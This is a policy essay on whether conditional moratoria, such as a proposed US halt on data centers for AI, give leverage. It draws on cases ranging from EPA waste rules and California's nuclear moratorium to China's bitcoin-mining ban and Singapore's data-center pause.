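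Even so, the threat got the agency to produce a national set of rules in under six years, in large part because EPA could write them without the consent of anyone who preferred a stalemate. A federal court ruled in 1986 that the White House budget office couldn't delay the rules past their deadlines by withholding its approval. Industry could object to a particular standard. Delay usually helps an industry that is resisting regulation, but here it would have hurt, because companies would have had almost nowhere to bury the waste if their objections had held up the rule beyond May 1990.

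Congress could have repealed the ban only by passing a new law, whereas keeping it required no action. The extensions of up to two years probably also made the ban more believable, because they reduced the chance that factories would have to close and that Congress would give in to their owners.

### The automatic budget cuts of 2011

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 also set an automatic penalty, this time to make Congress agree on a budget deal. It created a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to propose ways to reduce the deficit. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic spending cuts would begin in January 2013, split equally between defense and other programs. The cuts were meant to push both parties to negotiate, because Republicans would hate the defense cuts and Democrats would hate the domestic ones.

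The committee's leaders announced in November 2011 that they had failed. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months, and they took effect on March 1, 2013, reducing that year's budget by about $85 billion.

Nobody in this case could act alone the way EPA had. A proposal needed seven of the committee's twelve votes, so at least one member had to side with the other party. It then needed approval from both chambers of Congress and the president. Democrats wanted any deal to include higher taxes, which most Republicans would not accept.

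Each party also found the penalty more tolerable than the law's designers had hoped. Many Republicans disliked the defense cuts but preferred them to a tax increase. Democrats had secured exemptions for Social Security, Medicaid and several programs for the poor, which made the domestic cuts easier to accept than a deal that reduced those programs. In the terms of Nash's model, the no-deal outcome was bad for both parties, but each preferred it to the other's offer.

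The cuts were also in doubt because the politicians facing the penalty could cancel it. In October 2012, more than four months before the cuts began, President Obama said in a televised debate, "It will not happen." Congress did soften the cuts once they began causing problems. In April 2013, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, and within days Congress passed a bill to end the leave. In December, it restored some of the lost funding for the next two years in a budget agreement much smaller than the one the penalty was supposed to produce.

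These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. EPA's task was largely technical, while the budget committee had to settle a tax dispute that had divided the parties for decades. Still, based on the comparison, anyone drafting an AI moratorium has reason to check whether someone who wants to avoid the ban can satisfy its conditions, and whether anyone with the power to block a deal would be content with the ban.

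The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does poorly on both, because only Congress can end the halt, and members who liked it could vote against the laws needed to end it. A bill closer to the 1984 model would start a moratorium on a fixed date unless a named agency had issued safety rules by then. Companies would have a reason to help the agency finish, but also to press for weak rules, which the agency might accept if time was short, as EPA accepted dilution. An agency regulating frontier AI would also have fewer proven methods to draw on than EPA, which could base its standards on treatments that already worked, such as incineration.

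### Bills that nobody expects to pass

A ban might be useful even if companies are sure it will fail. In March 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* described the Senate version of the moratorium bill as "all but certain to fail". The same article quoted Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. The White House had just proposed limited federal regulation that would also bar states from writing their own AI rules. Carson thought relying on that proposal to pass was risky: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment."

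Carson warns that even if the bill has no chance this year, companies that block every milder law could face something like it after another election or a serious accident. This is still a threat in Schelling's sense, though an unlikely and distant one.

An extreme proposal may also make a moderate one look reasonable, even to people who think the extreme one has no chance. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect can be negative if the public comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

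*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested both possibilities. The first, with 1,116 Americans, was about animal rights. Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone. Depending on the participant, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Independently of this, its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The other experiment used the same design for the climate movement, with 1,656 participants.

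The moderates did gain support from radical *tactics*. Average support for them rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a hundred-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary between people). Participants also rated the moderates' tactics as less radical after reading about the violent group, which fits the idea that the contrast made the moderates look better. The effect didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

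Radical *demands* had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, although in the animal rights experiment they made participants identify more with the moderate group. They also reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, that support was 2.53 with the radical demand and 4.46 with the moderate one.

This is awkward for anyone who cites the research in favor of a moratorium bill, because Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are making a radical demand through legislation, one of the most conventional methods in politics. The closest match in the experiments is the group that had extreme aims but marched peacefully. Alongside that group, the moderates scored 5.12 instead of 4.90 on animal rights, and 70.19 instead of 68.44 on climate. Both differences are in the right direction, but they could easily be chance, because demands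 had no significant effect overall.

Simpson and his coauthors also warn that their design favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, people may hear about them months apart, and opponents may work hard to convince the public that the groups are the same. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) reports two more experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. A radical flank increased support for moderates in a dispute over food at a British university, but in the experiment on American opposition to fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

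None of these experiments measured what legislators or companies do, which matters most for leverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reporting offers some hints. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that called for a national moratorium in October 2025, said that people mostly dismissed the idea at first. He took the AI industry's heavy election spending as a sign that it now felt threatened. The industry may well have felt threatened, but one of the largest political committees was campaigning against supporters of strict AI regulation in general, so the spending doesn't show that companies feared a moratorium in particular. It does show that companies can respond to a threat they take seriously by trying to defeat the people making it.

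### Whether moratoria make AI safety a partisan cause

Some people who share Sanders's fear of losing control of AI opposed his bill in March 2026. They expected even a year without new construction to delay frontier AI by only months, since existing data centers would keep running and researchers would find ways to get more out of them. They worried more that the bill would make it harder to regulate computing power later. Much of the opposition to data centers concerns water and electricity, so voters and officials might come to see AI safety as an environmental cause of the populist left, an impression every later proposal would have to overcome. These opponents thought advocates should use their limited political influence to explain the dangers to legislators of both parties and build support for a treaty. Ideally, they thought, the bill would get people talking about a pause and then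 fail.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, doubted that the moratorium would produce even a radical flank effect. That effect needs moderates who want a gentler version of the same thing, and he couldn't find any. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the moratorium within hours, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". He thought another senator's AI proposal had almost nothing in common with it. He expected moderates to condemn the pause because this was an easy way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to growth. If they did borrow from the campaign, he thought they would probably take its concern about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

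Leicht is probably right that the bill had no obvious moderate partner at the time. But the condemnation he points to is less clearly bad for the bill's supporters. Simpson and his coauthors suggest that moderates might gain more from a radical flank if they openly distance themselves from it. A senator who calls a moratorium idiotic and then votes for mandatory safety testing has given safety advocates much of what they want. Leicht's objection holds if the senator condemns the moratorium and then does nothing.

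The evidence on partisanship was also mixed in March 2026. Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, but Leicht noted that ideas shared by the populist wings of both parties have seldom become law, because they still need votes from the center. State lawmakers from both parties were proposing pauses on data center construction. Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "no clear partisan divide on this issue", but she also said that the bills making progress were mostly modest ones to gather information. A Republican who opposes a data center in his district doesn't necessarily want the government to regulate AI models.

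Defenders of an alliance reply that safety advocates shouldn't ignore the largest group of people opposing AI companies. Residents have focused on data centers partly because they have real power at zoning boards. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could support a county's data center ban in exchange for a clause against releasing untested models in the county. The county might lack the authority to enforce the clause, but the dispute would at least make people ask what an untested model is. A ballot measure could publicize the same question even if it lost.

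Leicht acknowledges that a similar coalition has already had one success, when it helped to resist attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. He thinks it worked because people with different complaints can easily agree to stop something. Writing a moratorium is harder, and he expects safety advocates to lose most of the arguments over its details because groups concerned with jobs, energy prices and the environment have more voters and larger lobbies behind them. The same imbalance would affect any negotiation to lift the moratorium. A company might satisfy the larger groups with money and jobs, and those groups could then stop needing the safety advocates who had helped to make the threat believable.

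## Whether the ban ends when its conditions are met

Companies can look to earlier conditional halts for evidence of whether a ban will end if they comply. Of the five below, only the first ended quickly.

| Halt | Condition for ending it | Who controlled the condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | The biologists and their main funder | Most work resumed in 1975, with federal guidelines in 1976 |
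| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | A federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | The federal government | Still in force |
| New genetically modified crops in the European Union, 1998 | Stricter rules on risk, labelling and tracing | European governments and legislators | Approvals resumed in 2004, but many national bans continued |
| Insect-resistant aubergine in India, 2010 | Independent studies that satisfy scientists and the public | The environment ministry | Still in force |
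| Commercial whaling, 1986 | A new decision on catch limits, after a scientific review due by 1990 | Three quarters of the whaling commission's members | Still in force |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Soon after the first successful recombinant DNA experiments in 1972, some biologists in the field became alarmed that altered organisms might escape from a laboratory, and that harmless bacteria might acquire genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Herzog and Parson found that all the researchers complied, including those who thought the danger was exaggerated.

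The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading. When researchers met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, they relied mainly on containment. They still knew little about how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that familiar containment methods were enough for most work to resume. The conference held back only experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those using more than ten liters of culture. A minority thought that resuming work was reckless even with these limits.

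In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines instead of binding regulations, partly so that it could change the rules quickly. It began revising them within months, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than participants at the conference had thought. The guidelines covered only federally funded work, but most private companies followed them too because Congress was considering stricter rules.

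The pause ended quickly because the biologists who had stopped work could meet the condition themselves and badly wanted to resume their experiments. It also helped that the pause was narrow and that they could develop containment without the postponed experiments. But for the same reasons, the pause is a poor precedent for leverage. The biologists had imposed it on themselves, so they did not have to trust an opponent to lift it.

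Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better example. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same evening that NIH announced its guidelines. The city set up a review board of local people and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. The board met twice a week through the autumn while scientists explained their plans to people outside the field. It asked for more than the federal government did, including a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council adopted the rules in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

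The dispute lasted about eight months. The council had made the threat and could withdraw it without anyone else's permission, and the universities had the power to grant what it wanted. The city probably didn't want to keep its two large research universities waiting, which made the council's promise easier to believe.

### California's nuclear condition

In 1976 Californians argued about whether the conditions for avoiding proposed limits on nuclear power were sincere. Proposition 15, a ballot initiative, would have restricted nuclear power unless accident victims could receive full compensation and the legislature affirmed that every aspect of the technology, including waste disposal, was safe. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative*, an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes the central dispute as whether the initiative only required proper safety measures, as supporters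 said, or was a thinly disguised moratorium, as opponents said. The legislature passed milder laws shortly before the vote, and voters then rejected the initiative by about two to one.

Those milder laws also turned out to be a moratorium. Under them, the state can't permit a new nuclear plant until its Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste, chiefly spent fuel. A companion provision sets a similar condition for fuel-reprocessing technology. The laws didn't close existing plants, unlike Germany's later nuclear exit. Under the same legal code, California still officially encourages nuclear energy "wherever feasible" (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, legislative analysis, *AB 2647*, 2026).

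The Energy Commission has never found that the condition has been met. A utility could not have gotten closer to a permit by offering a safer reactor, sturdier fuel storage or cheaper electricity, because disposal was a federal responsibility. The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the place to bury it. Federal law requires Yucca Mountain to come first, so officials couldn't simply move to another site when President Obama withdrew support from the project. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reports that the Government Accountability Office later concluded his reasons were political, not technical. In June 2026, two Californians in Congress were still complaining that their colleagues were avoiding the problem (E&E News, *California Dems push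 Congress on nuclear waste*, 2026).

Power companies had nothing to concede, so they tried other ways around the ban. In 1978 they wanted an exemption for Sundesert, a large plant planned for the Southern California desert. Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported at the time that a legislative committee had voted the exemption down nine to four. Pacific Gas & Electric challenged the ban in court and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. The justices held that nuclear safety was a federal matter but that a state could refuse a plant on economic grounds, and nobody could estimate a plant's cost without knowing what would happen to its waste.

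It is hard to tell how much the utilities lost by this. New reactors cost billions of dollars, and Kaufman points out that nuclear construction stalled in every state that opened its electricity market to competition. Even without the moratorium, utilities might have built few new plants.

The condition was still California law in late 2026. A bill to amend it, AB 305, failed in February, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*. Another, AB 2647, would have exempted reactors whose designs had a federal license. Its opponents told Davis Vanguard (2026) that it was changed to a bill for a study a few days before a committee hearing. It became law in that form on September 30, and the study is due by January 2028 (CalMatters' *AB 2647*, 2026). Even a study was a change from 2021, when, the bill's sponsor says, state agencies modeling a carbon-free grid left out new nuclear plants because of the moratorium,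 so legislators knew less than they might have about its drawbacks.

Other states have dropped the condition. Sixteen states have restricted nuclear power in some way since the 1970s, according to the US Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Six have fully repealed their restrictions: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. Illinois first allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, then reactors of any size under the law described in Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026). Eight statewide moratoria remained in April 2026, including California's, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

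No permanent disposal site had opened before any of these repeals. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, said her state's law had required a disposal method that "quite literally, does not exist". The new law instead requires safe storage, which plants already have. To justify repeal, governors and legislators have mostly cited climate change, jobs and the need for electricity. So these moratoria ended decades later, when the states that had imposed them came to want nuclear power. The utilities' behavior seems to have had little to do with it.

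### The European halt on modified crops

In Europe, a halt on approving new genetically modified crops produced the rules its supporters had asked for. Under a 1990 directive, a company needed a risk assessment and European-level approval to sell a new genetically modified crop. Any member state could still block the crop at home if it had justifiable grounds to consider it dangerous. Approvals stopped in 1998. In June 1999, twelve governments, which together could block any further approval, announced that they would suspend the process until the European Union had stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and traceability (records that let inspectors follow a product back along the supply chain).

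The EU passed the new legislation in 2001 and 2003, and in 2004 it approved a crop for the first time in almost six years. This appears to fit the leverage argument, since the blocking group set conditions and let approvals resume once they were met.

However, approvals only trickled through afterward, and many were for imports. By Herzog and Parson's count, nine countries were still blocking cultivation a decade later. In 2015 the EU stopped trying to agree on planting and let each country opt out, which more than half did. A seed company that had paid for the new assessments and complied with the labelling rules still couldn't sell seed to farmers in most of Europe.

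Labels helped people who wanted to choose what they ate, but did not address the objections of opponents who distrusted large agricultural companies or thought the technology wrong, or of farmers who preferred not to compete with it. The twelve governments could honestly end their joint halt while several of them kept national ones, because they had promised nothing about national halts in their 1999 announcement.

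It's also unclear whether the new rules ended the halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, before approvals resumed, and the EU knew it might lose. The EU argued that there had never been a moratorium and that governments had only shown ordinary caution in the face of scientific uncertainty. The WTO's panel rejected this in September 2006. It found that a general moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 until at least August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", which broke trade rules. It also ruled against national bans in six countries because no proper risk assessment supported them.

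The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the labelling rules were legal, and the general halt had ended by the time it reported, so its ruling did not undo the concession. But the ruling shows a risk of using a halt as a bargaining tool. If the halt affects imports, foreign governments have a reason to challenge it, and they have no interest in the concession.

Herzog and Parson think the halt may have calmed the conflict in a cruder way, by exhausting both sides until they were willing to drop their most extreme positions. They note that attacks on field trials declined afterward. If they are right, the halt helped Europe, but not in a way that would encourage a company to make concessions early.

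### Bt brinjal in India and Bangladesh

In South Asia, aubergine is called brinjal. Its worst pest is a moth whose larvae bore into the shoots and fruit, and farmers spray heavily to control it. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a brinjal with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which makes the plant toxic to the larvae. India's regulatory committee cleared it in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public consultations in seven cities and then announced a moratorium on the crop in February 2010.

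The moratorium was to last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety for health and the environment to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals. Asilomar's condition could be met in either of two ways, but this one required both groups to agree, and Ramesh didn't say how anyone would measure the public's agreement. Mahyco could pay for more studies, but critics would not have considered them independent. Regulators later required a state government's consent before field trials of modified crops, and many states refused, which made it harder to produce the evidence that might have ended the moratorium.

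Bangladesh approved four varieties of Bt brinjal in October 2013. Its public agricultural research institute had bred them using Mahyco's gene, with support from the American aid agency USAID. Twenty farmers planted the first commercial crop in early 2014, and by 2018 more than 27,000 farmers were growing it.

The best evidence on how the crop performed comes from a randomized trial by Akhter Ahmed and colleagues at the International Food Policy Research Institute, published in 2019. The trial included about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in northwestern Bangladesh. Farmers in a randomly chosen half of the villages grew a Bt variety in the 2017–18 season, while the others grew the conventional version of the same variety. The Bt farmers used about 39 percent less pesticide by quantity and sprayed about half as often, and their net yields were about 42 percent higher.

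Random selection matters because in an ordinary survey the better farmers might have been the first to try the new seed. Both groups also grew the same variety, so the gene is the likely cause of the difference. But the trial covered one variety for one season. It couldn't show whether the moth would evolve resistance or whether the crop was safe to eat for decades, and Ramesh had asked about long-term safety.

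Critics also questioned who was behind the evidence, since USAID paid for both the trial and the crop's development. UBINIG, a Bangladeshi research and campaign group opposed to the crop, interviewed early growers and reported that many had lost money on poor harvests and did not want to plant it again. The growers it interviewed were not a random sample, and the first seasons may have gone worse than later ones, so its findings don't really contradict the trial's averages, but they do suggest that results varied a great deal between farms.

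None of this ended the moratorium in India. Bangladesh had grown brinjal with the same gene for several years, but Indian opponents could reasonably answer that this evidence was neither long-term nor from India. Meanwhile, some Indian farmers began growing Bt brinjal illegally. In 2019 campaigners reported a plot in the northern state of Haryana, and officials tested the plants, confirmed the report and had the plot destroyed.

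### Why pauses persist

California's condition depended on people who gained nothing by meeting it. Members of Congress from Nevada had no reason to accept the country's nuclear waste to help a California utility, and the utility had nothing to offer them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has a similar weakness.

Sometimes the body that is supposed to end a halt disappears. In 1975, after a short moratorium on funding for research with human embryos and fetuses, the U.S. government allowed the work to resume if an ethics board reviewed each proposal. According to Herzog and Parson, the board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Federal rules still permitted the research, but new proposals could not go ahead without a board to review them, even though Congress had not voted to stop them.

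A ban that requires evidence before it ends can also prevent people from gathering that evidence. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of case studies for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, which is partly because they have stopped even small experiments. India's restrictions on field trials had some of the same effect.

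Even when someone has the power to lift a halt, the incentives favor keeping it in place. Korzekwa observes that regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, little credit if it goes well, and hardly any blame for refusing something good. An Indian minister who approved Bt brinjal would have to answer for any harm that people later attributed to it, while farmers who go on spraying insecticide are much less likely to blame a minister for keeping the moratorium.

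The longer a halt lasts, the more its defenders' reasons can change. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers worry much less about spent fuel than their predecessors did, and that opponents of new reactors talk a good deal about money. Bob Keefe of E2, a group that works on environmental and economic issues, argues that solar, wind and batteries are the cheapest power available and the fastest to build. Solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants generated 70 percent of the electricity produced in California in 2025, which makes his argument much stronger than it would have been in 1976. Opening a national waste site would answer the objection written into the law, but not Keefe's objection about cost and speed.

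A ban can also gain new opponents over time. Supporters of the California study included construction unions, a large utility and a group called Mothers for Nuclear. The six state repeals show that such coalitions can win. But Wisconsin, the first state to repeal, had kept its restrictions for more than three decades, and few companies would make a concession now for a permit that could take that long. Repeals are also not necessarily final. As New Jersey lifted its moratorium, some Democrats in New York wanted their state to adopt a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

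The halts in California and India had no end date, but setting one doesn't always end a ban. The WTO's moratorium on certain intellectual property complaints was supposed to last five years from 1995. Members kept extending it without any real discussion, because that was easier than settling the dispute. Since 1996 Congress has used an amendment to each year's health budget to ban federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. The amendment expires with the budget, but legislators attach it again every year, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to fight over the whole spending bill. In 2014 the federal government paused funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Officials expected the necessary reviews to take about a year, but the pause lasted three.

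In each of these cases the people in charge found it easier to continue the halt than to end it. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on what happens if no one acts. If a halt lapses unless a legislature passes a new law, its supporters have to act to keep it, but if the deadline only requires a review and the halt then continues by default, the people who want to resume have to act to end it.

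### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for a moratorium on commercial whaling that set all catch limits to zero from 1986. It promised to reconsider by 1990, based on a report from its Scientific Committee. When the committee reported that some stocks could support hunting, the commission's members replied that they would lift the moratorium only after agreeing on procedures to make sure whalers kept to their quotas. The committee's chairman resigned over the commission's treatment of the committee's advice. Talks on the procedures then stalled.

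Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling joined the commission in large numbers during the 1970s and early 1980s to win the vote that set the limits at zero. After that, a little over a quarter of the members could keep them there. Japan spent years recruiting sympathetic countries, and critics accused it of buying their votes with aid, but it never came close to three quarters.

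Two of the causes that kept the other halts going also applied to the halt on whaling. The deadline didn't end the halt by itself, and many members had moral objections that no scientific report could answer. But unlike in California, where an indifferent third party controlled the condition, the opponents of whaling controlled it themselves and chose not to use that power to end the halt.

Many of them saw this as a success. Commercial catches stayed far below their earlier level even though some countries found ways to continue. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, while Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research. In 2018 a majority of the commission's members voted for a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary and rejected a Japanese proposal to allow it again. Japan announced that December that it would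 leave the commission, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the following July.

Supporters who wanted the whaling industry to accept strict quotas and inspections got less of what they wanted. The whaling countries had a reason to discuss such terms while they thought agreement would reopen the hunt. Once they concluded that the other side would reject any quota above zero, they had much less reason to offer anything.

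## Whether the banned activity moves elsewhere

A company that expects a ban to last can give up on negotiating and build somewhere else. The easier it is to move, the less the ban prevents, and the less its supporters can ask for in return for lifting it.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase a ban causes elsewhere, divided by the reduction at home. Suppose a state's moratorium stops 100 megawatts of data centers (the industry measures them by the power they can draw). Over the next few years, neighboring states add 90 megawatts, but they would have added 30 without the ban. The ban caused the other 60, so the leakage rate is 60 percent and the ban prevented 40 megawatts overall.

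The figure of 30 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. Ignoring it would put the leakage rate at 90 percent.

Counting megawatts can also understate how much pollution moves elsewhere. If a ban blocks 100 megawatts of data centers and 60 of them relocate to where electricity is 50 percent more polluting, those 60 pollute as much as 90 would have at home, so the ban cuts pollution by only a tenth. If the electricity there is twice as polluting, the ban increases pollution.

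In the earlier bargaining example, the public's share fell from 50 to 20 because industry could earn 60 elsewhere. So if 60 percent of the banned activity moves elsewhere and stays just as profitable, both the protection the ban provides and the concession the public can win fall by 60 percent.

But the two don't always fall together. If the business that moves is only half as profitable in its new location, industry has 30 without a deal and the public gets 35, although the ban still prevents only 40 megawatts. A competitor abroad might also take over the customers. The activity would then have moved abroad, but the company facing the ban would have lost the business and still want a settlement.

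### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining is one of the easiest large industries to move. Computers around the world compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. When some miners shut down, the others win more often, which gives them a reason to expand.

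China had 75.5 percent of the world's bitcoin computing power in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Its share had already fallen to roughly 40 percent by the spring of 2021, when provincial governments began closing mines. Beijing then banned mining nationally, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Computing power across the network fell by 38 percent in June. By July, the mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) that supplied the data reported almost no activity in China.

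Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the Bitcoin network's total computing power recovered within months, nearly reaching its earlier level by December 2021 and setting a record in February 2022. Some of the machines went to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia. But China's reported share of computing power also rose from zero in August 2021 to 22 percent in September.

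Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped and spent the summer hiding their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country. Ireland and Germany had large reported shares of mining at the time, despite having hardly any known mines.

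Bitcoin mining has continued in China since the 2021 ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* describes miners in Xinjiang using cheap electricity that the region can't transmit elsewhere. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) still ranked China third in the world by mining power, although enforcement in Xinjiang was reducing its total.

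| Share of bitcoin computing (percent) | Spring 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 44 | about 0 | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | about 1.6 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 17.2 |

The 2021 and 2022 figures come from the Cambridge pool data and the 2026 figures come from a different tracker, so small differences between the earlier and later figures mean little.

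The leakage rate was probably high, since the network replaced its lost Chinese computing within half a year, but the data don't show that it was close to 100 percent or allow a precise estimate. American mining was already growing quickly, from 10.6 percent of the total in January 2021 to 21.8 percent in June, and some of its later growth would have happened without the ban. Miners who secretly stayed in China are not leakage either, because they never left, but they make the reduction at home smaller than it first appeared.

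The move also changed the kind of electricity miners used. In China, many had used hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan during the wet months and coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia for the rest of the year. In *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) matched mining pools' location data to the local electricity supply. They estimated that the renewable share fell from an average of 41.6 percent in 2020 to 25.1 percent in August 2021, while the share from natural gas doubled to about 31 percent. Carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 17 percent, from 478 grams to 558. Kazakhstan contributed to the rise because it burns high-carbon coal in inefficient plants.

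De Vries and colleagues say only that emissions may have risen by this much. The pools represented 44 percent of all mining, and the electricity data were from 2019. The estimate is for a month in which China's reported share was zero. If many miners were still working there in secret, perhaps on Sichuan's summer hydropower, the true increase could have been smaller. But leaving out the doubtful Irish and German figures would raise the August estimate by another 3 percent. Total emissions also depend on how much mining the ban prevented, not just on emissions per kilowatt-hour.

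The country a banned activity moves to can become a worse alternative without any further action by the country that imposed the ban. Kazakhstan took in cryptocurrency miners after China banned mining, but it didn't have the capacity to keep them all. Its electricity supply began failing in late 2021, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued those who hadn't registered. By 2026 it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries.

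### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore stopped allowing new data centers in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7 percent of its electricity. The country is small and imports its energy and much of its water. The government passed no law, and according to a trade feature republished by BeBeez, companies learned of the halt when they could no longer get permits. The Economic Development Board later described the halt as a "temporary pause" for a review. It ended in January 2022.

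Developers crossed the strait to Johor, the nearest Malaysian state, where land and power were cheaper. *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) reports that Johor's capacity rose from 10 megawatts to more than 1,500 in three years. That figure comes from the market research firm DC Byte (2024), which counted data centers under construction, committed or in early planning as well as those in operation. Operating capacity grew fast, but by much less than the figure suggests. Even in July 2026, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) described plans for 7,000 megawatts as an eightfold increase, which implies that roughly 900 were operating.

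AsiaOne calls Johor the "US$35 billion" beneficiary of Singapore's pause. In Asterisk, Nat Purser also cites the pause to argue against a moratorium in the United States, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon went on to commit billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause surely contributed to Johor's boom, but most of the boom came after the pause had ended, when ChatGPT had set off a worldwide search for computing capacity. Malaysia also offered tax breaks and cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three years to one.

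Singapore could never have hosted the 7,000 megawatts planned in Johor, so most of that capacity can't be replacing data centers that Singapore turned away. The pause may still have caused more growth in Johor than it prevented in Singapore. Once the first developers had shown that Johor was a workable location, it could compete for projects that would otherwise have gone to other continents. In that case leakage would exceed 100 percent, though nobody has separated the pause's effect on Johor from that of demand for AI.

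### Why companies still paid to be in Singapore

Singapore reopened to new data centers in July 2022 by inviting companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), published by IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator, lists the requirements. The main technical test was power usage effectiveness, a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Applicants had to achieve 1.3 or lower, which meant that cooling and other overhead could add no more than 30 percent to the computing equipment's energy use. They also had to present plans for cleaner energy, better international connections and wider investment in Singapore's economy.

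Companies submitted more than 20 proposals for about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) lists the winners as Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. Their commitments included liquid cooling and more undersea cable capacity.

The government then set stricter terms. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) required applicants for a share of at least 200 megawatts to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 or lower and to run at least half the new capacity on sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls. Again more than 20 companies applied. Koh (2026) reports in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* that four won 50 megawatts each and promised to exceed the green energy minimum.

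These companies could have built in Johor, and some did. They still wanted to build in Singapore because some computing has to be near its users. A bank checking a payment for fraud needs a quick reply, whereas training an AI model takes weeks, so short delays matter little. w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* describes the resulting split, in which Johor offers scale while Singapore keeps the network connections and the work most sensitive to delay. Yee May Leong, who runs Equinix in Singapore, told Koh that cloud and AI applications typically need secure infrastructure close to the businesses using them.

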